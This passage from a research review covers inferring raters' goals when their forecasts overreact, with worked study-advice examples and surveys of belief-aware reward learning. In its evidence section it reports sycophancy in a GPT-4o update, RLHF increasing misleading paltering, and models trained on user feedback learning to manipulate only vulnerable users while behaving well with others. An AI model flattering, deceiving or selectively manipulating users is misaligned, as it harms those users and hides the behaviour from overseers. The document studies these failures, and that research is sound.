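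Lang and Forré prove that this approach can recover the rater's values completely if her beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate the features. Since nobody has a full list of a person's features, they also study looser models that "cover" the true one, meaning they can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such models from large pre-trained networks. Their work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the approach would perform with real raters.

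### Evidence from systems trained on approval

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

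The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

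Shapira and colleagues ran a more controlled test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions on which the user leans towards a wrong answer, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the best-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore also make a system more truthful, if the reward model gives truthful replies higher scores.

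*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and made language models more misleading. In a simulated marketplace, paltering (saying true things to mislead) increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. On two other benchmarks, these and other misleading behaviors increased by only about 4 to 10%.

Recent work suggests that the link between human preferences and flattery is weaker than it once seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the preferred answers in three large sets of human preferences are only somewhat more validating on average. Many pairs are tied, and the largest differences often occur where agreeing with the user is appropriate. In the user study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with an assistant designed to be objective than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41), but their satisfaction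 with two deliberately sycophantic assistants didn't differ significantly from their satisfaction with the ordinary one.

Most of this evidence is about agreeing with a user's existing belief, which a rater may reward out of politeness or because she shares the mistake. Very little of it concerns forecasts. The closest comes from simulated shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, in which satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit to users fell.

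In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 language models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. They scored each model's optimism as the sum of the two percentages minus 100, and 14 models scored above zero. They also compared models before and after post-training, which raised the score in all four Llama pairs and lowered it in all five Qwen pairs.

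However, this score can't distinguish optimism from a habit of giving high probabilities to whatever the question mentions. A model scores 10 whether it puts success at 60% and failure at 50%, or success at 50% and failure at 60%. The study also doesn't compare the forecasts with real outcomes. It shows that post-training can change how a model states probabilities, and that the direction of the change depends on the model family, but it doesn't show that approval makes forecasts too hopeful.

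*SoundnessBench* (2026), a clearer measure of over-optimism, suggests that human feedback may not be the main cause. It tests whether language models can recognise unsound research proposals. A model without instruction tuning caught only 19.0% of them, and the instruction-tuned version caught 19.2%. If a trained system seems too optimistic, testing the starting model as well can show whether the optimism was there before the raters' feedback.

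These studies show that optimisation can amplify an error that many raters share. None of them measured whether training on ratings teaches a system to provoke overreaction, so the claim that optimisation also amplifies raters' forecasting errors is still an inference.

### Warning signs after training

One warning sign is that ratings rise from one version of the system to the next while later outcomes stay flat or get worse. For study advice, the developers could compare each answer's initial rating with the student's test score a week later. A widening gap between ratings and outcomes is less worrying on its own and isn't enough to show overreaction, because independent errors also make ratings rise faster than true value.

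Another sign is that regret grows with initial satisfaction. Developers can measure regret by asking users to rate an answer when they receive it and again once they know the consequences, then subtracting the second rating from the first. Some increase is normal here too. If the errors in the first ratings are independent of true value and vary as much as it does, an answer first rated one point above average will turn out to be only half a point above average.

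A better test is whether the answers users liked most at first still turn out better than the rest. In the selection example, true value rises by 0.5 points for each extra point of initial rating when the error is independent, but falls by 0.28 points when fading gains crowd out lasting ones. A slope near or below zero is a strong warning. If overreaction is the cause, the disappointment should be greatest for answers that promise quick, visible results.

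Data from real users show why waiting for complaints isn't enough. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, apparently because they hadn't noticed.

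The study did not test whether regret grows with initial satisfaction, and it covers only users who chose to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the risky behaviour much, so the reward doesn't always reflect users' approval of such behaviour.

Averages can hide the problem if only some users are easily misled. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Developers should therefore compare ratings with later outcomes separately for different kinds of users,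 especially those most likely to be impressed by a quick result.

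## Correcting for the bias with a model of the rater's beliefs

Developers who discover that their raters overreact can still use the ratings. A rater who picks cramming because she expects it to raise next week's score reveals that she wants a high score. If the algorithm has a good model of how she forecasts, it can infer her goals from her choices, then rank the advice using more accurate forecasts than hers.

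### The correction step by step

1. Define the reward in terms of outcomes, such as points on next week's test, instead of attaching it to the answers themselves.
2. Write down a rule for how the rater forecasts those outcomes.
3. Put her forecasts inside the choice probability, and find the reward that makes her recorded choices most probable.
4. Score the options with that reward and the most accurate forecasts available.

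For the study advice, let f_A and f_B be the gains the rater expects from cramming and from daily practice, and let w again be the reward she attaches to each point. The choice probability becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βw(f_A − f_B)))

The rater expects 6.24 points from cramming and 5.28 from daily practice, and the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks cramming is 0.96. With β = 1, the algorithm has to solve

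w(6.24 − 5.28) = 0.96

The solution is w = 1, the true value. The fourth step replaces her forecasts with the real gains, 2.4 points for cramming and 4.8 for daily practice. The system then recommends daily practice, even though she chose cramming in most of her comparisons. In the belief-based preference model of Dandekar and colleagues, the choice probability also depends on a belief, but that belief is about how well the system will act.

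Sometimes no single reward function suits both a person's beliefs about the world and the real world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) prove this in *Expectation Alignment* with the example of a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe place. She believes that the left switch takes it there, but the right one does. The robot can't act once it has arrived, so a reward for actions can only go to pressing a switch. Any reward that looks right to her therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch.

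A reward for arriving at the safe place would avoid this problem. Similarly, rewarding test points rather than the advice "cram from old papers" lets the algorithm replace the rater's forecasts with better ones instead of keeping her mistake.

### Inferring goals from people with false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an early version of this approach. Its algorithm is given the route someone walks through a small town to find a meal. It predicts how a person would walk under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and gives more probability to the combinations that match the observed route.

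Suppose someone walks past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. If she probably thought the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain a route like this one, false beliefs were a common explanation, and the three kinds of explanation people gave most often were also the three the algorithm rated highest.

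The algorithm also allows for temptation. Someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person may set out for a café but give in when she passes a doughnut shop. In one test, she ate doughnuts on two days out of three, and on the other day took a route to the café that avoided the temptation. An algorithm that treats lapses as random noise infers that she prefers doughnuts. The algorithm that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed that she does.

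With a margin of error of 7 points, that 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. It does suggest that people don't simply assume someone likes best what she chooses most often. But the walker was imaginary, so the judges had no real tastes to go by, and their agreement doesn't prove the algorithm right.

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried a similar method on ratings from real people. Participants watched a robot fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could carry an umbrella, but this risked spilling the coffee. Half saw a humanoid robot and half a plain mobile one. Before the demonstrations, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made it less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

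Gong and Zhang's method, which allows for false beliefs, correctly inferred from the ratings alone that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. When they made it assume that everyone knew the true risk of spilling, it found the opposite. Only 12 people per robot gave usable answers, so this is a small demonstration. The method also estimates people's beliefs from the same ratings as the reward, which creates another difficulty.

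### What happens if the forecasting rule is wrong

The study-advice calculation worked because the algorithm used the rater's exact forecasting rule. Real developers would have to estimate the rule from a pilot study or borrow one from published experiments. This table shows what the algorithm learns from her choices if it assumes a different rule. The third column uses only her choices between cramming and daily practice. The last column also uses her choices between each piece of advice and no advice, in equal numbers.

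| Implied persistence the algorithm assumes | Assumed lead of cramming, in points | w from one pair | w from three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (no correction) | −2.40 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 + 0.8ρ | −0.72 | −1.33 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 + 0.6ρ (her real rule) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 + 0.4ρ | 2.64 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the algorithm assumes that the rater counts none, 20%, 40% and 60% of the gain that will fade. The 20% rule is closer to the truth than no correction, but with a single pair it gives a worse answer. Under that rule, she should expect daily practice to score 0.72 points higher than cramming. Because she picks cramming 72% of the time, the algorithm infers that she dislikes high scores, and the dislike has to be strong for such a small difference to explain her choices.

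The estimate of w is most erratic when the assumed share is about 29%, because the assumed lead of cramming is then close to zero. At 28% the algorithm gets w = −20, and at 30% it gets w = 8. No pilot study could measure a rater's habits precisely enough to make the estimate reliable in this range.

Assuming too much overreaction is safer in this example. The 60% rule gives w = 0.36, which has the right sign and still ranks daily practice first. But this weight is too low, which can lead to bad advice when the system has to weigh test scores against something else. Suppose daily practice has a drawback that reduces reward by 1.5 units. Its true advantage over cramming before the drawback is 2.4, so it is still the better advice, but at w = 0.36 the algorithm estimates that advantage at only 0.87 and recommends cramming.

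The published weights of 45% to 63% from the forecasting experiment would give a similar result, with w between 0.70 and 0.33 for this rater.

The last column shows that with the extra comparisons, w is positive under every rule, and the 20% rule does better than no correction. Developers who plan to use a belief model should therefore collect comparisons in which the options differ in several ways, and repeat the fit with a range of plausible rules. If w changes sign within that range, developers can't tell from the ratings what the rater wants.

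### How much a small modelling error can matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a dial. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost identically to the model, but whose real reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

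For example, suppose someone likes low settings on a dial but greatly overrates a narrow sliver right next to the maximum. If the only recorded action is her turning the dial to its maximum, the algorithm infers that she likes high settings. Yet because the sliver is so narrow, her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the algorithm's model of her. Hong and colleagues admit that such a person is contrived, because the bias has to sit exactly on the actions that happened to be recorded. Overreaction, by contrast, affects every option whose benefits fade.

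Their second theorem limits the error when choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that the logarithm of each probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. Roughly, if raising the parameter makes an option less popular, raising it further can't make the option popular again. Many ordinary models of choice have this property, but Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a small grid on which going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

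When the condition holds,

average squared error in the reward ≤ 2 × divergence / curvature

Divergence measures how badly the assumed model, given the true reward, predicts the person's real choices. Curvature measures how sharply, at minimum, the fit to those choices worsens as the reward moves away from the best estimate. The algorithm picks the reward that fits the choices best, so the true reward must fit them somewhat worse, but not much worse if the divergence is small. If the curvature is also large, the true reward must be close to the estimate.

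Even under this condition, a more accurate model of the person can make the learned reward worse, as the study-advice case shows. Hong and colleagues conclude that the reward will steadily improve, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that. Given the true reward, an algorithm with no correction predicts that the rater will pick cramming 8% of the time, and one with the 20% rule predicts 33%. She picks it 72% of the time, so the 20% rule is the better model, and the divergence falls from 1.23 to 0.33. But the curvature also falls, from 0.44 to 0.10, because the assumed difference between the options is now so small that her choices provide little information about w. The inequality allows w to be off by about 2.4 without the correction and 2.5 with it. The actual error rises from 1.4 without the correction to 2.3 with it.

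*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives a bound of a similar shape for a learning system with wrong beliefs about the current state. When those beliefs are fairly accurate, their contribution to the bound grows with the square root of the belief error, so cutting the error to a quarter only halves that contribution.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for people who are wrong about what their actions do, which is the closest case to a bad forecast. The divergence is at most

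2 × number of actions × largest reward × belief error / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, even a belief error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 8. That is much too loose to predict the error in a real project.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction, or paid too little attention to the future. Small biases caused small errors in the learned reward, and the error grew smoothly as the bias became stronger.

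The team then collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from these flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumes expert flying can infer the wrong position. The estimate improved gradually as the researchers made the algorithm's model of the pilot more like the real players.

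This was a favourable test, because the researchers moved the assumed model straight towards a policy copied from the same people's flights, and a project that guesses a forecasting rule has no such target. Each experiment also had only one unknown number in the reward. Even so, the results suggest that the worst-case theorems, including Skalse and Abate's theorem on wrong transition probabilities, are a poor guide to what usually happens.

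### When a bias makes choices more informative

A biased person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one if the algorithm knows her bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality*, using simulated people with many kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control.

In the clearest example, a driver had to merge into traffic. The researchers gave her one of four rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so her behavior revealed almost nothing about which reward she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed, and merged normally if she didn't.

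Chan and colleagues measured success by log loss, which is lower when the algorithm gives the true reward a higher probability. Guessing uniformly among four rewards gives a log loss of 1.386. The algorithm scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver and 0.690 with the short-sighted one, roughly equivalent to giving the true reward probabilities of 25% and 50%, respectively.

Overreaction can also have this effect, depending on the options. The rater in the study-advice example exaggerates the difference between a 12-point and a 6-point gain from cramming, expecting a gap of 3.12 points instead of 1.2. If the algorithm knows her rule, each of these choices carries about 1.5 times as much information about w as a correct forecaster's would. But her error shrinks the gap between cramming and daily practice from 2.4 points to 0.96, so the algorithm needs about 2.4 times as many of those comparisons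 to estimate w equally well.

Chan and colleagues also found that when their algorithm treated biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial guess. The uncorrected w of −0.4 is an example. It implies that people prefer low test scores, whereas we would have guessed the opposite before seeing any ratings.

The correction didn't have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random noise. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. The study-advice case follows this pattern with three pairs of options but not with one. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, and they caution that gaining from a bias still requires a precise model of it.

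### Estimating the believed value instead of assuming it

Marklund and Van Roy offer a way to avoid specifying the rater's beliefs in advance. They assume that she judges a clip by its bootstrapped return:

S = sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state)

Here V is the believed value, and the probability of choosing one clip over another follows the usual formula, with S in place of the true reward. The algorithm treats both the rewards and V as unknown and searches for the combination that makes the recorded choices most probable. It then keeps the rewards and discards V, so the rater's beliefs don't have to be correct.

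The method can distinguish rewards from V because rewards count at every step of a clip, while V counts only once. Take the rater who approves of the treasure-seeking robot's step to the left because she wrongly thinks the robot will reappear on the right. Suppose she compares two clips that both end at the left edge, but in one of them the robot waits there for two extra steps. If she valued the edge for itself, she would prefer the clip with the waiting, but she prefers the other one because waiting delays the treasure. V is the same for both clips and cancels out, so her choice can only reflect the rewards.

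Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which this works in general. It rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function describes the rater's preferences between complete futures, including futures that involve chance.
- She has some picture of how events unfold, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the whole future that she imagines following it.

The rater's beliefs about events can be wrong, but the events in a clip must affect the future she imagines only temporarily. Under these axioms, some combination of rewards and believed values reproduces all her choices between clips. The theorem also shows that the rewards in every such combination correctly describe what she wants from complete futures, so an algorithm that finds any of these combinations has found her goals.

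In a test of the method, two simulated raters judged clips of a robot on a grid of 25 squares. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The raters often disagreed about very short clips, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both.

Learning took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with learned rewards scaled from 0 to 1. That is a lot for such a small grid, although the researchers had made the task harder by removing all pairs that ended on the same square. When they multiplied one rater's believed values by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower. Showing only pairs that ended on the same square sped it up, especially when the believed values were large. Raters who exaggerate future benefits would probably slow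 learning in the same way, so these pairs should be particularly useful for them.

### Where the bootstrapped return stops working

The method allows for almost any mistaken belief about a final state, but the belief must depend only on that state. Some forms of overreaction don't meet this condition. Suppose two students end a clip in the same position, and the correct forecast for both is 14 points. One student's forecast has just risen from 10, while the other's has been 14 all along. A rater with diagnostic expectations and θ = 0.5 predicts 16 points for the student who has just improved and 14 for the other. V has only one value for that position, so the algorithm has to attribute the extra two points to something that happened during the clip. Developers could fix this by including the previous forecast in the description of the state, but they would then have more values to estimate.

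Real raters may judge clips in some other way. If they count only the rewards they can see, the method still works, because V is then zero everywhere. But Marklund and Van Roy show that their method and the two alternatives they consider all fail if raters judge each action by how it compares with the best action and are wrong about what actions do. Knox and colleagues model human preferences as this kind of comparison. Marklund and Van Roy tested their algorithm only on simulated raters who followed the bootstrapped return, so their results don't show which description fits people better.

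A more basic problem arises when people rate a single finished answer. The rater reads two pieces of study advice before any student has followed them. Neither contains a test score, so the whole of S is believed value, and her choices reveal only that

V(A) − V(B) = 0.96

Several explanations fit this equally well:

| Reward per point (w) | Lead she expects for cramming, in points | Product |
|---|---|---|
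| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| −0.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 |

The first row is the true explanation. In the last row, the rater forecasts correctly and wants low scores. More ratings of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.96 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. If the developers set V to zero to get an answer, they return to the ordinary reward model, which treats the rater's believed value as the reward.

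Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their method relies on clips that show both actions and outcomes, so that the rater can judge to some extent whether the robot is achieving her goals. A transcript of a whole term's tutoring could meet this requirement if it included the test results. Marklund and Van Roy expect the bootstrapped return to matter most in complex tasks with delayed consequences, but in those tasks a clip is also least likely to last until the outcome. For single answers, developers still need information about the rater's beliefs that doesn't come from her choices, such as the numerical forecasts collected in a pilot study.

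## Whether the bias can be learned from the ratings

Estimating the raters' bias from existing ratings would save developers the time and money of collecting forecasts, but the same ratings can fit raters with different biases and goals. In the study-advice example, the 72% preference for cramming fits both a rater who wants high scores but overreacts (w = 1 per point) and a rater who forecasts correctly but wants low scores (w = −0.4). More comparisons of the same two pieces of advice would not distinguish between them.

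A different comparison would. The ill-wisher would rather the student got no advice, so she would pick cramming over no advice only 28% of the time. The overreacting rater would pick it about 998 times in 1,000. Unfortunately, ruling out the ill-wisher still leaves many explanations. These three raters would make the same choices between cramming, daily practice and no advice:

| Reward per point (w) | Implied persistence, cramming | Implied persistence, daily practice |
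|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

True persistence is 0.2 for cramming and 0.8 for daily practice. The rater in the last row doesn't overreact. She is right about cramming, expects too little from daily practice, and cares a lot about each point. Adding lighter versions of the same advice would not help, because w and implied persistence would still affect her choices only through their product.

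Developers can narrow the possibilities by assuming a forecasting rule. If they assume that the rater counts all of the lasting gain and the same share of every fading gain, only w = 1 and a share of 40% fit all three comparisons. But the estimate then depends on how often she prefers no advice. She does so in only about two of every 1,000 comparisons with cramming and five of every 1,000 with daily practice, so a few careless clicks would ruin the estimate. Lighter versions of the advice would make these rates easier to measure, but the estimate would still depend on the assumed rule.

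### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes her false beliefs and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So even knowing what the person would do in every situation isn't enough to determine her reward. A system that adopts one of the compatible rewards could lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

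An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given a program for the behaviour itself, a few more lines are enough for any of these absurd explanations:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever the reward.
- She earns a point for doing exactly what she does, and maximises her points.
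- She loses a point for doing exactly what she does, and minimises her points.

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of any reward it receives. In the study-advice example, the opposite explanation would be that the rater wants low scores but reliably acts against her own wishes.

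Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it must describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Critics dispute this step because the shortest description of someone's behaviour may well include her real goals and biases, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements includes the law of gravity. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since they would contain the sensible one plus a few extra lines of code. Defenders answer that the shortest program for predicting people might contain nothing resembling a goal. I find the critics' point reasonable, but it does little to rule out the mirror-image explanation, which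 needs hardly any extra code.

Gong and Zhang make the more practical point that the impossibility result applies when the planner is completely unknown. If developers assume a particular way that raters turn goals and beliefs into ratings, the data can rule out some combinations of goals and beliefs. They concede that several combinations may still fit, as in the table of three raters.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative assumptions" because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For instance, assuming that raters want students to do well rules out the ill-wisher. To choose among the three raters in the table, developers also need either data on how raters forecast or an assumption about it.

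### Estimating goals and beliefs together

Several research teams have tried to estimate both goals and beliefs from the same behaviour. Gong and Zhang's method, which recovered people's preferences about the coffee robot, also did fairly well in a simulation where the true reward was known. A simulated person rated a robot moving around a 7 × 7 grid, with a good square in one corner and a bad one in another. She wrongly believed the up and down controls were reversed. The distance between the learned and true rewards was 12.2 with their method and 26.7 with a version that assumed she understood the controls. When she had all four directions mixed up, the distances were 12.6 and 24.0.

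The simulated ratings seem to have followed the general formula the method assumes, which makes the test favourable to the method. The method also starts with assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely, which help it choose between explanations that fit the ratings equally well.

The central difficulty is that, without some extra constraint, an algorithm can't tell whether a person values an outcome highly or is too optimistic about reaching it (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Wei, Zeng and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs are probably accurate, with an adjustable setting for how accurate, and say that this reduces the ambiguity "to some extent".

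The assumption that beliefs are accurate suits the skilled demonstrators it was meant for, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about raters who overreact. If the only data are the rater's choices between cramming and daily practice, almost any forecasting rule can explain the 72% exactly, given the right w. The choice among these rules then depends only on the assumption, which implies that the rater is an ill-wisher who forecasts correctly.

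Joint estimation works better when the data include a case where the false belief makes no difference. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated someone walking through a grid of blocks to one of two goals. Some blocks had gaps, but she didn't realise she could walk through them. In one grid she could reach her favourite goal without using a gap, and she went there. In two others she couldn't, so she went to the other goal.

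An algorithm that assumed the walker knew about the gaps confidently inferred that she preferred the goal she had visited twice. An algorithm that also allowed for the possibility that she didn't know inferred her preference correctly. Rane and colleagues showed the same routes to 100 people and asked them separately what the walker knew and which goal she preferred. People's answers were closer to those of the algorithm that allowed for both possibilities. The problem was easy, with only two possible beliefs and two possible preferences. Still, the grid with the open route suggests that a rating project should collect some choices that don't depend on a forecast.

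### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a person's beliefs and goals in separate steps. They first observe her doing tasks whose goals they know, and look for beliefs that would make her actions sensible. They then keep those beliefs fixed while inferring her goal in a new task.

A single known task isn't enough to learn a person's bias. If she is always trying to reach the same target, anything she does can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight there. If she has several targets, the same beliefs have to explain movements in different directions.

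Reddy and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who had mixed up the four direction buttons on a 7 × 7 grid. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn her reward when it assumed she knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the beliefs learned from the known tasks. Estimating beliefs and reward together worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

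They also recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. The landing pad could be in any of nine places, and the algorithm always knew where it was. The algorithm used each player's five unassisted attempts per place to infer that people played as if the game ran more slowly, and with weaker forces, than it did. The researchers then added software that translated each key press into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect.

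With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are good evidence that the learned beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were correct, because the software also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to land. The human study also didn't test whether knowing the beliefs helps an algorithm infer an unknown goal.

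### Learning the whole planner

Reddy and colleagues assumed that people plan well but are wrong about the effects of their actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid assuming any particular bias. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned a map and a reward into a plan, then searched for the reward that would make the network produce a given person's plan.

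The experiments simulated 12 kinds of people, who planned in one of six ways, with or without random errors. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged how likely a step was to go wrong. For each kind, the network learned from 7,000 plans with known rewards and was then used to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. A second method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

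Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. The method with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the method without them about 86%. When they instead trained the network on the standard assumption that everyone is Boltzmann-rational, it averaged 79.7%, so learning the bias worked better. But when they removed the perfect-planning start from the method without known rewards, the planner collected almost nothing, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

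The less encouraging finding is that a neural network is a rather inaccurate planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that assumed everyone planned perfectly:

| Simulated person | Learned planner | Exact planner, assuming no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, no random errors | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Short-sighted, no random errors | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 79.2% | 8.7% |
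| Short-sighted, with random errors | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 89.5% | 71.9% |

The exact planner did better than the network for every kind of person who made no random errors, even though its assumption was wrong for most of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact planner did badly with most people who made random errors, and real raters make many. It would have been useful to test an exact planner that allowed for those errors. Until someone does, a simple explicit model with both noise and overreaction seems a more sensible starting point for a rating project than a network that has to learn everything.

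Shah and colleagues' results also show that predicting people well is a poor test of whether an algorithm has inferred their goals correctly. They rearranged the walls and measured how well each method predicted a perfect planner's moves. One network that started from scratch was right 72.4% of the time, the best result, but its inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet its inferred rewards were worth 98.1% of the maximum.

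A belief model that predicts new ratings well can still be wrong about what raters want. Hong and colleagues found that better predictions go with more accurate rewards, but they measured the predictions of a model that had been given the true reward. Developers don't have the true reward, so they can't run that check.

### Collecting the missing information

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker that closely resembles the study-advice problem. A player has a very strong hand, and her opponent can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, but she doesn't fold. If she wants money, she has probably gone by the odds and expects to win. If she is in love with him and wants him to win, she has probably taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the two cards. We could find out which she wants by watching what she does when she knows his hand.

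Developers can similarly ask raters to choose between stated outcomes, such as a student scoring 60 or 65 next week. This choice requires no forecast, so a rater who wants the student to do badly will pick 60 if they answer honestly. Developers can also supply the goal and ask raters which advice will lead to the higher score, regardless of what else they think of the advice. The overreacting rater would choose cramming about seven times in ten, while a rater who forecasts correctly would choose it about once in ten.

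The table shows what each kind of data can establish in the study-advice example:

| Data | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings of the two pieces of advice | The product of β, w and the lead she expects for cramming | How much each contributes |
| Past students with known scores | True persistence (0.2 and 0.8) | Everything about the rater |
| Her forecasts for those students | Implied persistence (0.52 and 0.88) | What she wants |
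| Choices of advice with the goal supplied | β, once her forecasts are known | What she wants when nobody supplies a goal |
| Choices between stated outcomes | Whether she wants high scores, and how many points she would give up to save the student effort | How she forecasts |

She forecasts a 0.96-point lead for cramming. If she chooses it 72% of the time when the goal is a higher score, β must be 1. If she also chooses it 72% of the time in ordinary ratings, w must be 1. The system can then use the known scores to correct her ranking.

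This calculation assumes that β is the same in both tasks, which is plausible if raters read the same answers with the same care. Taking β from the choices between stated outcomes would be a mistake, because almost everyone can see that 65 is more than 60, so those choices will be much more consistent than ratings of long answers. The calculation also assumes that raters use the same forecasts when they rate as when someone asks them for a number, and the experiments by Fan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

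Raters who find it hard to give numbers can judge which of two outcomes is more realistic. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose questions like this for improving the simulators that AI systems use to plan. In their example, one clip shows an agent reaching its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another shows it taking seven steps to go around. Someone who has to say which clip is better at the task may choose the shortcut, but someone who has to say which is more realistic will probably reject it. Their formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different quantity in place of the reward:

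P(A judged more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L_A − L_B)))

Here L is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to a clip. The formula has no term for how desirable the clip is.

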